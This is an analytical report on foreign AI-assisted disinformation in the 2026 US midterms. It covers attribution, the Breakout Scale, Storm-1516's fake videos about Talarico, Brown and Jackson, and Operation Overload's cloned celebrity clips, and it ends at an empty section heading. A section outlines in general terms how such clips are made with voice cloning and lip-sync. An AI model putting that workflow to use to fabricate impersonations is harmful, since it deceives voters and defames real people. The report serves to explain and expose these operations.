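# Russian, Chinese and Iranian use of AI in disinformation around the 2026 US midterm elections

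## What was reported in October 2026

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted in midterm elections, which fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Control of both chambers of Congress was at stake. In the weeks before the vote, US intelligence officials, members of Congress and private research firms accused Russia, China and Iran of running influence operations against American voters. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape what people in another country think or how they vote, and a covert one hides who is behind it. Governments have long run such operations, but by 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) could do more of the work, from faking a video to helping plan a campaign.

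In mid-October, Bloomberg's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that all three countries were using AI tools to step up disinformation before the vote. The story relied on anonymous people familiar with US intelligence and on independent researchers, most of whom agreed to be named. Some of its claims are much better supported than others.

The best-supported claim is that online campaigns aimed at US voters were already under way. Drozdiak's intelligence sources said this without hedging, and outside researchers had by then published examples. Two of the sources added that Russia had been the most aggressive of the three countries. The claim that operators were using AI to make their material is also well supported, at least for Russia. A month earlier, researchers had found a Russian network posting videos that appeared to be AI-generated.

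Drozdiak wrote that operators had used chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, and that US officials feared the same methods might be used in the midterms. It was not clear that they had been. The cases OpenAI had made public the week before mainly concerned Latin America and the Iran war, though some of the Iranian comments touched on US politics. Leah Siskind, an AI researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued to Drozdiak that operators who had done this in Europe had no reason to hold back in the United States. That is a sensible inference from Europe to the United States, but someone who read only the headline would believe more than the story supports.

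Finally, Drozdiak's sources said there was no evidence that foreign actors were targeting voting infrastructure or trying to meddle with vote counts.

The story's only source for what each country wanted is one unnamed person. According to this person, Russian actors were trying to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, China-backed efforts targeted specific races that mattered for US policy towards China, and Iranian efforts aimed to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. All of this matches what US agencies had reported about the three countries in earlier years. That makes the account more plausible, but it is unclear whether the source was passing on new findings or repeating the agencies' existing view.

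The Russian embassy did not answer Drozdiak's request for comment, and Iran's mission to the United Nations could not be reached by telephone. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said China was "opposed to the dissemination of disinformation for political purposes". Lauren Bis, speaking for the White House, said the administration was taking decisive action to protect elections, citing prosecutions, infrastructure security and the protection of voters from fraud. The administration had already closed the main federal units that tracked foreign influence, arguing that they curtailed free speech.

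### Influence and interference

Officials and researchers distinguish election influence from election interference. *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) defines influence as any effort by a foreign government or its agents to shape an election through voters' views, what candidates say and do, or how parties operate. This includes open state broadcasters such as Russia's RT, covert disinformation and illegal campaign money. Election interference means disrupting the conduct of the vote or the count, for example by phoning a bomb threat to a polling place, locking up voting data with ransomware, breaking into a database to change who is eligible to vote, or altering the totals in a counting system.

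Some cases are close to the line between influence and interference. If a foreign operator spreads a false story that hackers have got into the voting machines, that is influence, because nobody has touched a machine. The Council calls this perception hacking. Iranian hackers did break into Donald Trump's campaign in 2024, but that was not election interference on this definition either, because a campaign's computers do not record votes. According to congressional sources in Matishak (2026), *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, officials also kept seeing foreign powers probe electoral systems but had no evidence of attempts to tamper with them.

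Drozdiak's sources had said there was no evidence of interference, and every other account of the 2026 intelligence agrees. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, went further, telling reporters that nothing pointed to "the capability or the intent to do interference". He did describe "a pretty robust influence environment". From here on, this report covers influence operations.

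### Earlier elections, 2016 to 2024

In 2016 Russia used social media to inflame social and racial divisions and to help Trump against Hillary Clinton, and US agencies say it has run online operations in every federal election since. China has worked on a smaller scale, mostly against candidates for lower offices who criticised Beijing. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in July 2024 US officials were watching for China to repeat its efforts in the 2022 midterms, and that they regarded Iran as a "chaos agent" trying to undermine confidence in elections. Officials began warning about AI that year. According to Michigan Public (2024), they said that Russia had spread altered videos of Kamala Harris, that Iran was generating social media posts and articles for fake news sites in English and Spanish, and that China was using AI in its broader efforts to stir up divisive topics. VOA reported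 that officials also conceded the Harris videos could have been made without AI. Axios's *2024's triple threats on election disinformation* (2024) described an indictment in which the Justice Department alleged that Russia had paid nearly $10 million to hire American influencers. Microsoft found that some campaigns got little authentic engagement while unwitting Americans amplified others, according to ABC News' *Efforts by Russia, Iran and China to sway US voters may escalate*. Matishak's sources said that a classified review the agencies finished in 2025 found no successful foreign interference in the 2024 election. The review ranked Russia's influence campaign, for Trump and against Harris, as the most significant of the three countries' campaigns.

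### From the first leaks to the October assessment

Drozdiak credited the New York Times and the Washington Post with the first reports on the 2026 intelligence. The Times published its report on 18 September. According to the summary in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), intelligence analysts had concluded in recent months that the Kremlin had authorised another digital campaign to amplify divisions among Americans. "Authorised" implies that the decision came from the Russian government rather than a contractor looking for business. Officials told the Times that the campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones, while Bloomberg described AI as giving the operators a boost. These accounts are compatible, since AI can make each video cheaper to produce even if the campaign as a whole is smaller. The officials and researchers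 who spoke to the Times found Chinese activity less visible than either Russian or Iranian activity.

Five days later Matishak reported that the administration had given Congress its report on foreign threats to the midterms. It was due by law in May, 180 days before the vote. Administration officials indicated that AI tools had increased the number of actors involved, including Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, and other groups with fewer resources than a state. They also said they would write two more classified reports before the election but issue no further declassified information or warnings. In 2024 the agencies had issued public statements, sometimes more than once a week. Without them, the public had to learn the government's view from anonymous officials and members of Congress.

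On 21 October, Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, held a roundtable with reporters about a classified assessment that had reached Congress in the preceding days, but they could not give details. According to *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026), Himes said the Russians were spreading distrust of institutions and of voting machines to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy", and that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts.

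In Bloomberg's story the week before, Warner had told Drozdiak what AI tools "can help" foreign actors do, such as plan an operation and pick its audience. Skuratov (2026) reports in *Росія розпочала таємну кампанію проти американських кандидатів, які підтримують Україну*, a Ukrainian summary of Politico's report, that Warner then said Moscow was using AI to spread its narratives faster and to target Americans more precisely, citing the assessment. If that is right, Russia was using AI in the midterms for more than making videos. But Warner gave no example, and using AI to choose an audience is less than using a chatbot to plan a whole campaign.

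Two accounts of China's activity differ in certainty. Matishak wrote that the assessment had found China "again engaging in targeted influence efforts". In a Reuters report published by KSL, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, Himes said there was "no reason to believe" that China had *not* been making such efforts, as it had in the past. His statement is a presumption, which is weaker than a finding. The Chinese embassy called the comment a false allegation and a smear. The White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

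Reports changed little before polling day. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report of 1 November that US intelligence officials were tracking "familiar efforts" by Russia, China and Iran.

### Democrats, or anyone who backs Ukraine

Warner and Himes, both Democrats, spoke less than two weeks before the election. A spokesman for Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House intelligence committee, accused them of disclosing the assessment selectively. According to Skuratov, the spokesman called this a gross breach of trust at best and an attempt to deceive the public at worst, and complained that Democrats gladly publicised Russia's activity while barely mentioning China's. In his quoted remarks, he did not dispute any particular finding about Russia.

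Reports on the roundtable differed about whom Russia opposed. Matishak wrote that Moscow was trying to harm the Democratic Party, and Reuters quoted Warner as saying that Russia "is going after Democrats". In NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), the two lawmakers described an intelligence report that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. Politico reported the same, though in the summary by Meduza, *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026), the lawmakers believed only that Russia *could* target both parties. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, named both groups.

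The versions can be reconciled by separating Russia's motive from its choice of targets. If Russia's main concern is American support for Ukraine, and Democrats back Ukraine more often than Republicans do, an operation that picks targets by their position on Ukraine will mostly hit Democrats. The agencies also say Russia has favoured Trump since 2016, which gives it another reason to target Democrats.

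Most of the evidence that researchers have published concerns Russian attacks on Democrats. The September videos that the Times described targeted Democratic Senate candidates in nine states. Jean le Roux, a researcher at Graphika, a firm that investigates online networks, told the Times that the Russian campaigns were not targeting Republican candidates in the same way, according to InternetUA's *Росія активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців напередодні проміжних виборів* (2026). The social network X said in October that fake accounts had targeted candidates across the political spectrum, but its statement covered Russian, Chinese and Iranian networks together. None of these accounts names a Republican whom Russia attacked. However, the two Democrats who told reporters that Russia also opposed some Republicans had nothing obvious to gain by saying so, which is a reason to believe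 them on that point. The attacks on Democrats were visible online, but the aim of opposing Ukraine's supporters in either party is set out in a document the public cannot read.

### How investigators attribute an operation

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who is behind an operation. Investigators usually first connect new material to an operation they already know, then connect that operation to a government or someone who works for one.

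The first step in attribution depends largely on recognising an operation's habits. When two fake videos about a Senate candidate appeared on X in October, Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub and several other research groups attributed them to a Russian operation. Linvill told NPR that the operation recognisably films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces for other people's. The videos also spread in a familiar way. A month-old account with few followers posted them, 15 accounts that Linvill had flagged as bots shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three large accounts shared one of the videos with their followers. Researchers said those three had amplified the same operation's stories before. Each clue is weak on its own, because anybody can buy a face-swapping tool and a large account may repeat a false story because its owner believes it. The combination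 is hard to explain by chance, though a careful imitator could in principle copy that too.

The second step needs different evidence, such as company records, leaked documents, court cases or secret intelligence. An example is Doppelgänger, an operation known for cloning newspaper websites and run by the Social Design Agency, a Russian consultancy under US and EU sanctions. In October the threat intelligence firm Alethea identified a new Doppelgänger campaign on X. More than 50 fake accounts, many of them posing as Israeli women, had been posting in synchronised waves since 7 October, claiming that American support for Israel was collapsing. A separate network of over a thousand accounts then inserted those posts into unrelated conversations. InternetUA's summary of the Times report mentions no use of AI in this campaign. US officials told the Times that they did not know of the campaign,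 but that the intelligence services had noticed Doppelgänger and its parent company becoming more active before the midterms.

The two sides seem to have reached this conclusion separately, so each supports the other's finding. Similarly, in September 2024, US officials said that Russian operatives had staged a video accusing Harris of a hit-and-run, a week after Microsoft had reached the same conclusion.

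Agreement between anonymous officials and named lawmakers is weaker evidence, because Drozdiak's intelligence sources and the two Democrats may well have been describing the same classified analysis. If so, they count as one source. Anonymous sources like these are good evidence of what the agencies believe, especially when several people say the same thing and a member of Congress later repeats it on the record. They are poor evidence of why the agencies believe it, since readers cannot check the reasoning and Drozdiak's sources did not say how confident the analysts were. The claims about Russia can be tested against videos and accounts that outsiders have examined. Bloomberg's description of what each country wanted came from a single person, and there is much less evidence for checking claims about motives.

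### The Breakout Scale

Identifying who made a video does not show whether it had any effect. Drozdiak noted that the effect on the midterms is hard to determine, partly because an operation may be meant to shift opinion on a broad subject, such as aid to Ukraine, rather than the result in one district. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, too many things influence how people vote for anyone to isolate the effect of one disinformation campaign. Investigators therefore often measure how far the material spread, which is easier.

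The usual measure of an influence operation's impact is the six-level Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at Graphika, published in 2020. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses the scale in its reports on the misuse of ChatGPT.

| Level | How far the operation has spread |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | It stays on one platform, and nobody outside the community where it started picks it up |
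| 2 | It reaches new communities but on one platform only, or it appears on several platforms and catches on in none |
| 3 | It appears on several platforms and real users pass it on in several of them |
| 4 | It leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other people with very large audiences amplify it |
| 6 | It brings about a policy response or some other action in the real world, or it carries a call to violence |

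An operation's score can rise quickly, so it applies only to the moment it was assigned. The score measures spread, so a story can reach level 5 without changing anyone's mind. Raw view counts do not determine the level, and they can be unreliable. According to Meduza, Bloomberg found that some Russian clips on X reached up to 200,000 views within an hour and then stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts, a sign of purchased or automated traffic.

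Doppelgänger's October campaign would probably score a 2. It ran on more than one platform, using X and a set of cloned news sites. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, said that none of its posts drew many views or much interaction, but that the messages had probably reached some people, judging by the number of posts and the comments beneath them.

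## Storm-1516's fake videos about Senate candidates

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos of a man who called himself Zyon Lewis. He falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexually assaulting him in 2012, when Talarico taught at a middle school in San Antonio. The real Zyon Lewis, a former pupil of Talarico's, says that he is not the man in the videos and that no assault took place. Several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staging videos and spreading them through paid or sympathetic influencers. By 28 October, similar fakes had appeared about two other Democratic candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine.

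### From a new account to 857,000 views

The operators created the X account in September. They gave it Lewis's name and a handle that almost copied the web address of his Facebook page. The profile listed a location in the United States, but NPR reported that X had publicly flagged the account as possibly using a proxy, such as a virtual private network, which can disguise where a user is. The account had few followers, so hardly anyone would have seen the videos without help.

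The 15 accounts that Linvill, the Clemson researcher, flagged as bots shared the post at once, probably to make it look popular. About 12 hours later, three large accounts put one of the videos into new posts. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, described one account that picked up the video as right-wing, with 185,000 followers. The large accounts' followers now saw the accusation under a name they knew, and had little reason to look for the month-old account behind it.

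Other X accounts then pasted the large accounts' posts into replies to politicians and journalists. If a politician or journalist had quoted the false claim, even angrily, it could have reached a much bigger audience. NPR did not report that any of them repeated it.

By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. But copies of the videos were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report.

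Alethea, the firm that also found the new Doppelgänger campaign, reported that one of the two videos drew roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked* (Shalev, 2026), published on election day, gave a total of more than 1.3 million. If both figures count the same thing, about two thirds of the views came in the first day, and the suspensions came too late to prevent most of them.

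A view on X means that a post or video appeared on somebody's screen, and one person or bot can produce several. The view count does not show how long anyone watched, whether they believed the man, or whether they could vote in Texas. A lack of likes and reposts revealed bought traffic behind other Russian clips, but NPR gives Alethea's figure for the Talarico video without like or repost counts, so readers cannot make the same check.

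On this evidence, the videos reached about level 2 of the Breakout Scale. They spread from the operation's own accounts to new communities, but NPR traced them only on X. News outlets covered them as fakes rather than repeating the accusation.

### Fake newscasts about Brown and Jackson

The Associated Press report named a second target, Sherrod Brown, who was running against the Republican senator Jon Husted. The false story about him was a one-minute television news segment rather than a confession to camera. According to *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026), by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, the clip imitated WOIO, Cleveland's Channel 19, and falsely claimed that four former staffers had accused Brown of sexual assault. The fact-checkers searched the station's website and two news search engines and found no such report, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated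 Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026).

A third clip appeared on X on 28 October. It looked like a report from WABI-TV 5, a station in Maine, and falsely claimed that Troy Jackson, the Democrat challenging Senator Susan Collins, had threatened to cut disobedient staff in half with his logging axe. Kim Petry, the station's general manager, told Lead Stories that WABI had not produced, aired or authorised the video and had asked X to remove it (*FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff*, 2026).

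The stories included some accurate details. From 2011 to 2013, Talarico did teach language arts at the school named in the video, and the people pictured in the Brown clip had worked for him. Linvill told NPR that Storm-1516 prefers to build on stories Americans are already telling each other. He thinks people are very hard to persuade of anything new, but an operation can strengthen a belief they already hold.

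### What AI did and what people did

Linvill considers face swaps typical of Storm-1516. In these videos, an actor performs and AI changes the actor's face. It is less clear that the operation made the Talarico videos this way.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the man's lips and face did not fully match the sound, his blinking looked artificial, his voice was flat, and his body and the background stayed unusually still. The stillness fits at least as well with software animating a photograph and adding a synthetic voice, without an actor, as it does with a face swap. Lewis himself thought that someone had taken pictures from his Facebook account and made an AI video out of them, but a face swap needs pictures too, so this does not show which method was used.

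The experts were more confident that AI was involved than about how it had been used. NPR reported that Graphika thought the makers had "likely" used AI. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) says the firm judged the videos "very likely" to be deepfakes. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, told the Associated Press that AI had likely generated the Talarico video.

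Lead Stories also ran the two Talarico videos through a commercial detection tool, Hive Moderation, which scored them as 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Such scores are less reliable than they look. In October 2024 Lead Stories (2024) used several detection tools on a Storm-1516 video about Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. One tool reported "substantial evidence of manipulation", and Lead Stories concluded that the picture and sound were fake. Later analysis found that the makers had not used AI and that the video showed a man pretending to be somebody else, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to the technology. The case for AI in the Talarico videos is stronger because it also rests on visible faults and on the opinions of Farid and Graphika. The real Lewis has said that the videos are false, which holds whether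 or not their makers used AI.

The two newscasts used less AI. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that the makers dubbed new words over genuine local broadcasts with synthetic voices. Hive's scores for the Jackson clip, which may not be reliable, fit this description: 99.1% for the speech and only 12.3% for the picture. Faking a newscast this way requires AI only for the newsreader's voice, which it can produce cheaply. Farid called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake".

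People still had to choose the candidates, find a suitable former pupil and decide what to accuse Talarico of. A chatbot could have helped with the research or the script, though neither Linvill nor Graphika told NPR that one had. Storm-1516 also hires actors. Linvill's team found that it had repeatedly used West African migrants living in St Petersburg, according to YAC News.

People also do the work of getting large accounts to share a video. Linvill compared the operation to a marketing company that pays an influencer to praise a shoe. The influencers belong to the audience they address and know what it wants to hear. One of the three large accounts that shared the Talarico video had advertised for paid partnerships on X. Its owner may have been paid to share the video, but NPR reported no evidence of payment, and the owners of such accounts may also spread a false story because they like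 it.

### The people whose names the operation used

Lead Stories spoke to Lewis by telephone on 21 October, a day after the videos appeared. Lewis, who had watched them, said "It's not me" and called them "very bad AI". He said Talarico had never abused him and was a great teacher who, from what he had seen, had never behaved oddly towards him or any other pupil. According to Shalev's newsletter, the San Antonio police had no report of the alleged assault.

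The Brown clip used pictures of several of his former staff, including Haya Akbik, who had interned in his office several years earlier. Akbik told the Associated Press that any claims the clip attributed to her were "completely made up". She was upset for herself and for Brown, since the makers had used her name and reputation to harm him. She urged Congress to regulate what she called AI slop.

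Using a real person helps the operation because anyone who looks up the name will find a man of the right age who went to the right school, and may stop checking. But reporters can find him too. A fact-checker established with one phone call that the Talarico videos were fake, which would have been harder if the accuser had been invented. Neither Lewis nor Akbik was running for office, but Lewis had to talk to a reporter about a sexual assault that never happened, and Akbik had to publicly deny accusing a former employer of sexual assault.

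JT Ennis, a spokesman for Talarico, responded that powerful people were slandering Talarico "with AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories" because they could not beat him with the truth.

### How strong the link to Storm-1516 is

The evidence of Storm-1516's involvement is strongest for the Talarico videos. Graphika assessed with high confidence on 21 October that Storm-1516 had made them. According to YAC News, Linvill's group at Clemson and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reached the same conclusion. Linvill explained that accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. The operation had also told almost the same lie about Walz, but by 2026 anybody could have copied that plot from news reports, so the overlap between accounts is better evidence. The three groups were probably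 looking at many of the same accounts on X, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

Linvill told the Associated Press that the Brown clip was "likely" the work of the same network. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also linked the clip to a Russian influence operation.

Of the three clips, the one about Jackson has the weakest link to Storm-1516. Lead Stories showed that it was fake but did not say who had made it. The attribution to Storm-1516 comes from YAC News, a small activist outlet that publishes articles without bylines. The attribution is plausible because the clip used the same technique as the one about Brown and came out at about the same time, but a copycat could also have made it.

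Other Russian videos had already targeted all three men in September. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* attributes them to a different operation, Overload, which fakes celebrity statements and news reports.

As of the night before the vote, Shalev could find no statement from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI or the director of national intelligence that named Russia. CISA, which had publicly identified some videos as Russian in past elections, did not answer the Associated Press. Senator Mark Warner said after a classified briefing that AI ads were hurting Talarico and Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, but the remark Shalev quotes does not mention a particular video or operation.

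### Who is thought to run it

Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren first noticed the operation in late 2023, after new YouTube channels began posting videos of supposed whistleblowers describing corruption in Ukraine. The videos had similar visuals and scripts, and the same accounts promoted them. Microsoft named the activity Storm-1516 in April 2024, using its usual label for emerging groups, "Storm" plus a four-digit number. It later changed the name to Neva Flood after concluding that a Russian state actor was responsible. Most researchers still use the old name.

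Storm-1516 grew out of the Internet Research Agency, a "troll factory" in St Petersburg, and took on some of its staff, according to a YAC News summary of government and press reports. The businessman and mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin ran the agency until he died in August 2023. NBC News reported that Storm-1516's video team probably works from an office in St Petersburg.

The evidence of state support comes from US and British sanctions. In December 2024 the US Treasury found that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had paid a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news websites. A year later Britain imposed sanctions on the same think tank for coordinating support for Storm-1516. Together, the two findings connect the GRU to Storm-1516 through one intermediary, but they do not show that the GRU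 ordered the videos about Talarico or knew about them in advance. YAC News, which is openly hostile to both Moscow and Trump, notes that no published evidence shows contact between Storm-1516 and the Trump campaign or any Republican body.

In the fullest count of Storm-1516's work, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, or nearly four a month. Thirty-five attacked Ukraine's leaders, and about 20 concerned elections in Europe and the United States. This supports Linvill's view that Ukraine is the main issue for Russia, even when the target is an American candidate.

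VIGINUM found that the operations spread their fakes in the same way. A throwaway account, or a paid stranger posing as a witness, publishes the fake. Websites that look like news outlets then report it as news. Finally, Russian state media, embassies and other Russian networks push it to a wider public. Two outside partners help with the middle stage. John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer, runs CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that hosts many of the stories. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that Prigozhin founded in 2021, has repeatedly republished the videos.

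In NPR's account, the Talarico videos skipped much of this route, spreading from a new account to bots to influencers in about half a day. NPR mentions no fake news site or embassy. With two weeks left before the vote and early voting already open, the operators may have thought speed mattered more than a plausible source.

### The 2024 videos about Walz and torn ballots

The Talarico videos closely resemble one from October 2024, when Walz, also a former teacher, was running for vice-president with Kamala Harris. In the four-minute video, a man claiming to be Matthew Metro falsely accused Walz of sexually assaulting him when he was a pupil in 1997. The real Metro had attended the school where Walz worked, but AAP's *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, an Australian fact check, confirmed that he was not the man in the video.

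Metro was 45 and living in Hawaii. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said that Walz had never taught him and that the impostor's teeth, hair, eyes and nose were all different from his. Two years later the operation used Lewis's likeness as well as his name, and chose a man the candidate had actually taught. AI can account for the copied likeness, but finding a real former student needed only better research.

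The better fake does not seem to have spread further. Copies of the Walz video appeared on TikTok as well as X, and it reportedly reached millions of people, according to the AI Incident Database. A 2024 report in the database also describes claims about Walz appearing on MSN, a Microsoft-owned news site that republishes other outlets' stories, which would put the claims at level 3 or 4 of the Breakout Scale. The Walz video may have spread further because a candidate for vice-president attracts more attention than a candidate for the Senate. X's response may also have mattered, since it suspended the original account within about two days in 2026, whereas in 2024 it put a "manipulated media" label on the Walz video. These differences make it hard to judge from the comparison what AI contributed.

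Storm-1516 also posted a staged video in the same month of 2024 that purported to show someone tearing up ballots cast for Trump. Like the Walz video, it needed only a performer and a few props, but it targeted trust in the election itself and could appeal to people who had no opinion of either candidate. US intelligence agencies publicly blamed Russia for the Walz video, but not for the Talarico videos in 2026.

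Other Russian fabrications have spread further than any of these videos. YAC News reports that JD Vance, Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. have each repeated stories that researchers trace to Storm-1516 or to another Russian network. Repetition by such prominent people is level 5 on the Breakout Scale.

### The same methods in Europe, and the final days

On 23 October Graphika published a report on what the Russian operations active in the midterms had been doing in Europe. According to NPR, they had targeted elections in France, Germany and elsewhere during 2026, using AI-generated audio and impersonating politicians, celebrities and news outlets. Linvill said that they had "run this playbook in half a dozen other countries in the past six months", always with stories that make a candidate look degenerate, corrupt or incapable. The report covered more than one operation, so not all of this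 was Storm-1516's work. YAC News attributes to Storm-1516 attacks on opponents of the far-right Alternative for Germany and of Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's Hungarian party.

The Foundation to Battle Injustice, one of Storm-1516's partners, also laundered a story in Germany. On 7 September it published a supposed investigation alleging that Chancellor Friedrich Merz was trying to sabotage opposing parties before Berlin's state election. Graphika found that a pro-Kremlin journalist then republished it on another website and on X. The European cases are good evidence that these operations can quickly reuse a method in a new country, but not that the method changes votes in Europe or the United States.

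Kaplan of Alethea told NPR that attacks in the last stretch of a campaign are less about changing voters' minds than about stirring up anger or fear, which could affect who turns out. She compared Russia to a "dark money PAC", an American political group that runs advertisements without revealing its donors. The false accusation of sexual assault, made the day after early voting opened, is equally consistent with either aim, and nobody has measured its effect on turnout in Texas.

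The researchers told NPR that they expected more fakes, and that around election day these would focus on voting and the handling of ballots, as in 2024. A false story about ballots did circulate before the vote, claiming that dozens of Pennsylvania election workers had said the state's former governor, Tom Wolf, and a former official, Kathy Boockvar, ordered them to destroy Trump ballots. Lead Stories debunked it, but it was not traced to St Petersburg. According to Newsroom America, it came from a Facebook page that listed its category as "comedian", and the label disappeared as the story spread to other platforms.

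## Fake celebrity and news clips from Operation Overload

On 11 and 12 September 2026, more than five weeks before the Talarico videos, another Russian operation used the faces and voices of film actors to try to turn Americans against the Democratic Party. At least eight posts on X each contained two short videos in which well-known Americans seemed to explain why nobody should vote for Democrats. Researchers attributed the videos to Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka.

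### The September clips

Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group of analysts that tracks pro-Russian bots, found the clips. According to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), the group had 16 videos impersonating Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd, Alyson Hannigan and others. All carried CNN's logo and the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. In most, the actor claimed to have learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that voting for them was now impossible. The supposed offences ranged from corruption to using children "for their own purposes". Some clips attacked individual candidates. One accused Roy Cooper, who was running for the Senate in North Carolina, of wanting to let in another 12 to 15 million immigrants to keep groceries cheap. Every video ended by asking viewers to share it.

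The campaign's start date is uncertain. Meduza dates the first reports to early September. Lautman (2026) wrote in a newsletter article of 16 September, *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, that researchers had found the 16 videos over the previous few weeks. The posts that The Insider could date are from 11 and 12 September.

More videos followed, and by 18 September the network had posted two waves within a week, on Bluesky as well as X, according to NV's summary of the New York Times report. Some imitated the BBC, the New York Times and CNN, and they accused Democratic Senate candidates of corruption and antisemitism, among other things. Graphika attributed this activity to Overload.

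The conservative columnist Greenfield (2026), in *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, doubted the Russian link, arguing that voice cloning and video fakes are so widely available that a teenager with a gaming PC could as easily have made the clips. He is right about the tools, but the attribution does not depend on them. Antibot4Navalny gave The Insider links to the original posts, which the newsroom says confirm that the accounts belong to Overload's network. The Insider did not publish the links, to avoid spreading the videos, so readers cannot check this claim. Graphika's attribution is more credible because Graphika is a named firm with a reputation to lose.

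In the six weeks before the American clips, The Insider had reported on three Operation Overload campaigns in Europe. Two were about French presidential politics, and one falsely claimed that Germany was embezzling money meant for Ukrainian drones.

### How many people saw them

Very few people seem to have reacted to the celebrity clips. Greenfield's column includes a passage, apparently from the news channel MS NOW, saying that the most popular posts drew only dozens of interactions. Greenfield took this as proof that the story was not worth telling.

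Bloomberg found that the operators inflate view counts, so the much higher view counts are not evidence of a larger human audience. The September clips would score a 2 on the Breakout Scale because they appeared on two platforms but did not catch on in either.

### Making a celebrity clip

The makers start with genuine footage, which is plentiful for actors because they give many interviews in good light with clean sound. Veltman (2026), in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, reported that deepfakes of late-night television hosts are easier to create than other kinds. This is probably because there is also plenty of footage of hosts, who spend hours every week talking towards a fixed camera.

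Voice-cloning software can then reproduce the pitch, tone and rhythm of the actor's speech from a sample that is often less than a minute long. The makers type a script, the software reads it in the actor's voice, and they put the new sound over the original video. The lips still move to the original words, so the makers can use lip-sync software to redraw the mouth frame by frame, or cut away to other footage while the voice continues. Finally, they add a logo and a caption, which takes only ordinary editing software.

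Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, describes the Parker clip as real footage with a cloned voice and CNN's logo added. Lautman describes it the same way. By these accounts, the operatives used AI mainly to clone the voice. Somebody still had to choose the actors and decide what they should say, although a chatbot could have drafted the scripts.

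Before voice cloning was this easy, propagandists had to trick actors into recording videos for them. The Record's *Russia doctors custom videos by US actors to create anti-Ukraine propaganda* describes an earlier campaign by a Russia-aligned group, which Microsoft uncovered. Someone appears to have asked American actors, through sites such as Cameo that sell personal video messages, to plead with a man called "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse. Microsoft found seven of these videos, which the group had doctored to suggest that Ukraine's president was a drug addict. The requests had to sound innocent, which limited what the actors could seem to say. With voice cloning, propagandists can add lines that no actor would have recorded for a fee, such as the one about Roy Cooper.

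Overload adopted AI gradually. In October 2024, Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, judged that the operation was almost certainly using generative AI, but called its use of synthetic voices and images "exploratory". By the following spring, Oremus and Jiménez (2025) described its typical product as real images with AI-generated voice-overs.

### Why the operation wants fact-checkers to see its fakes

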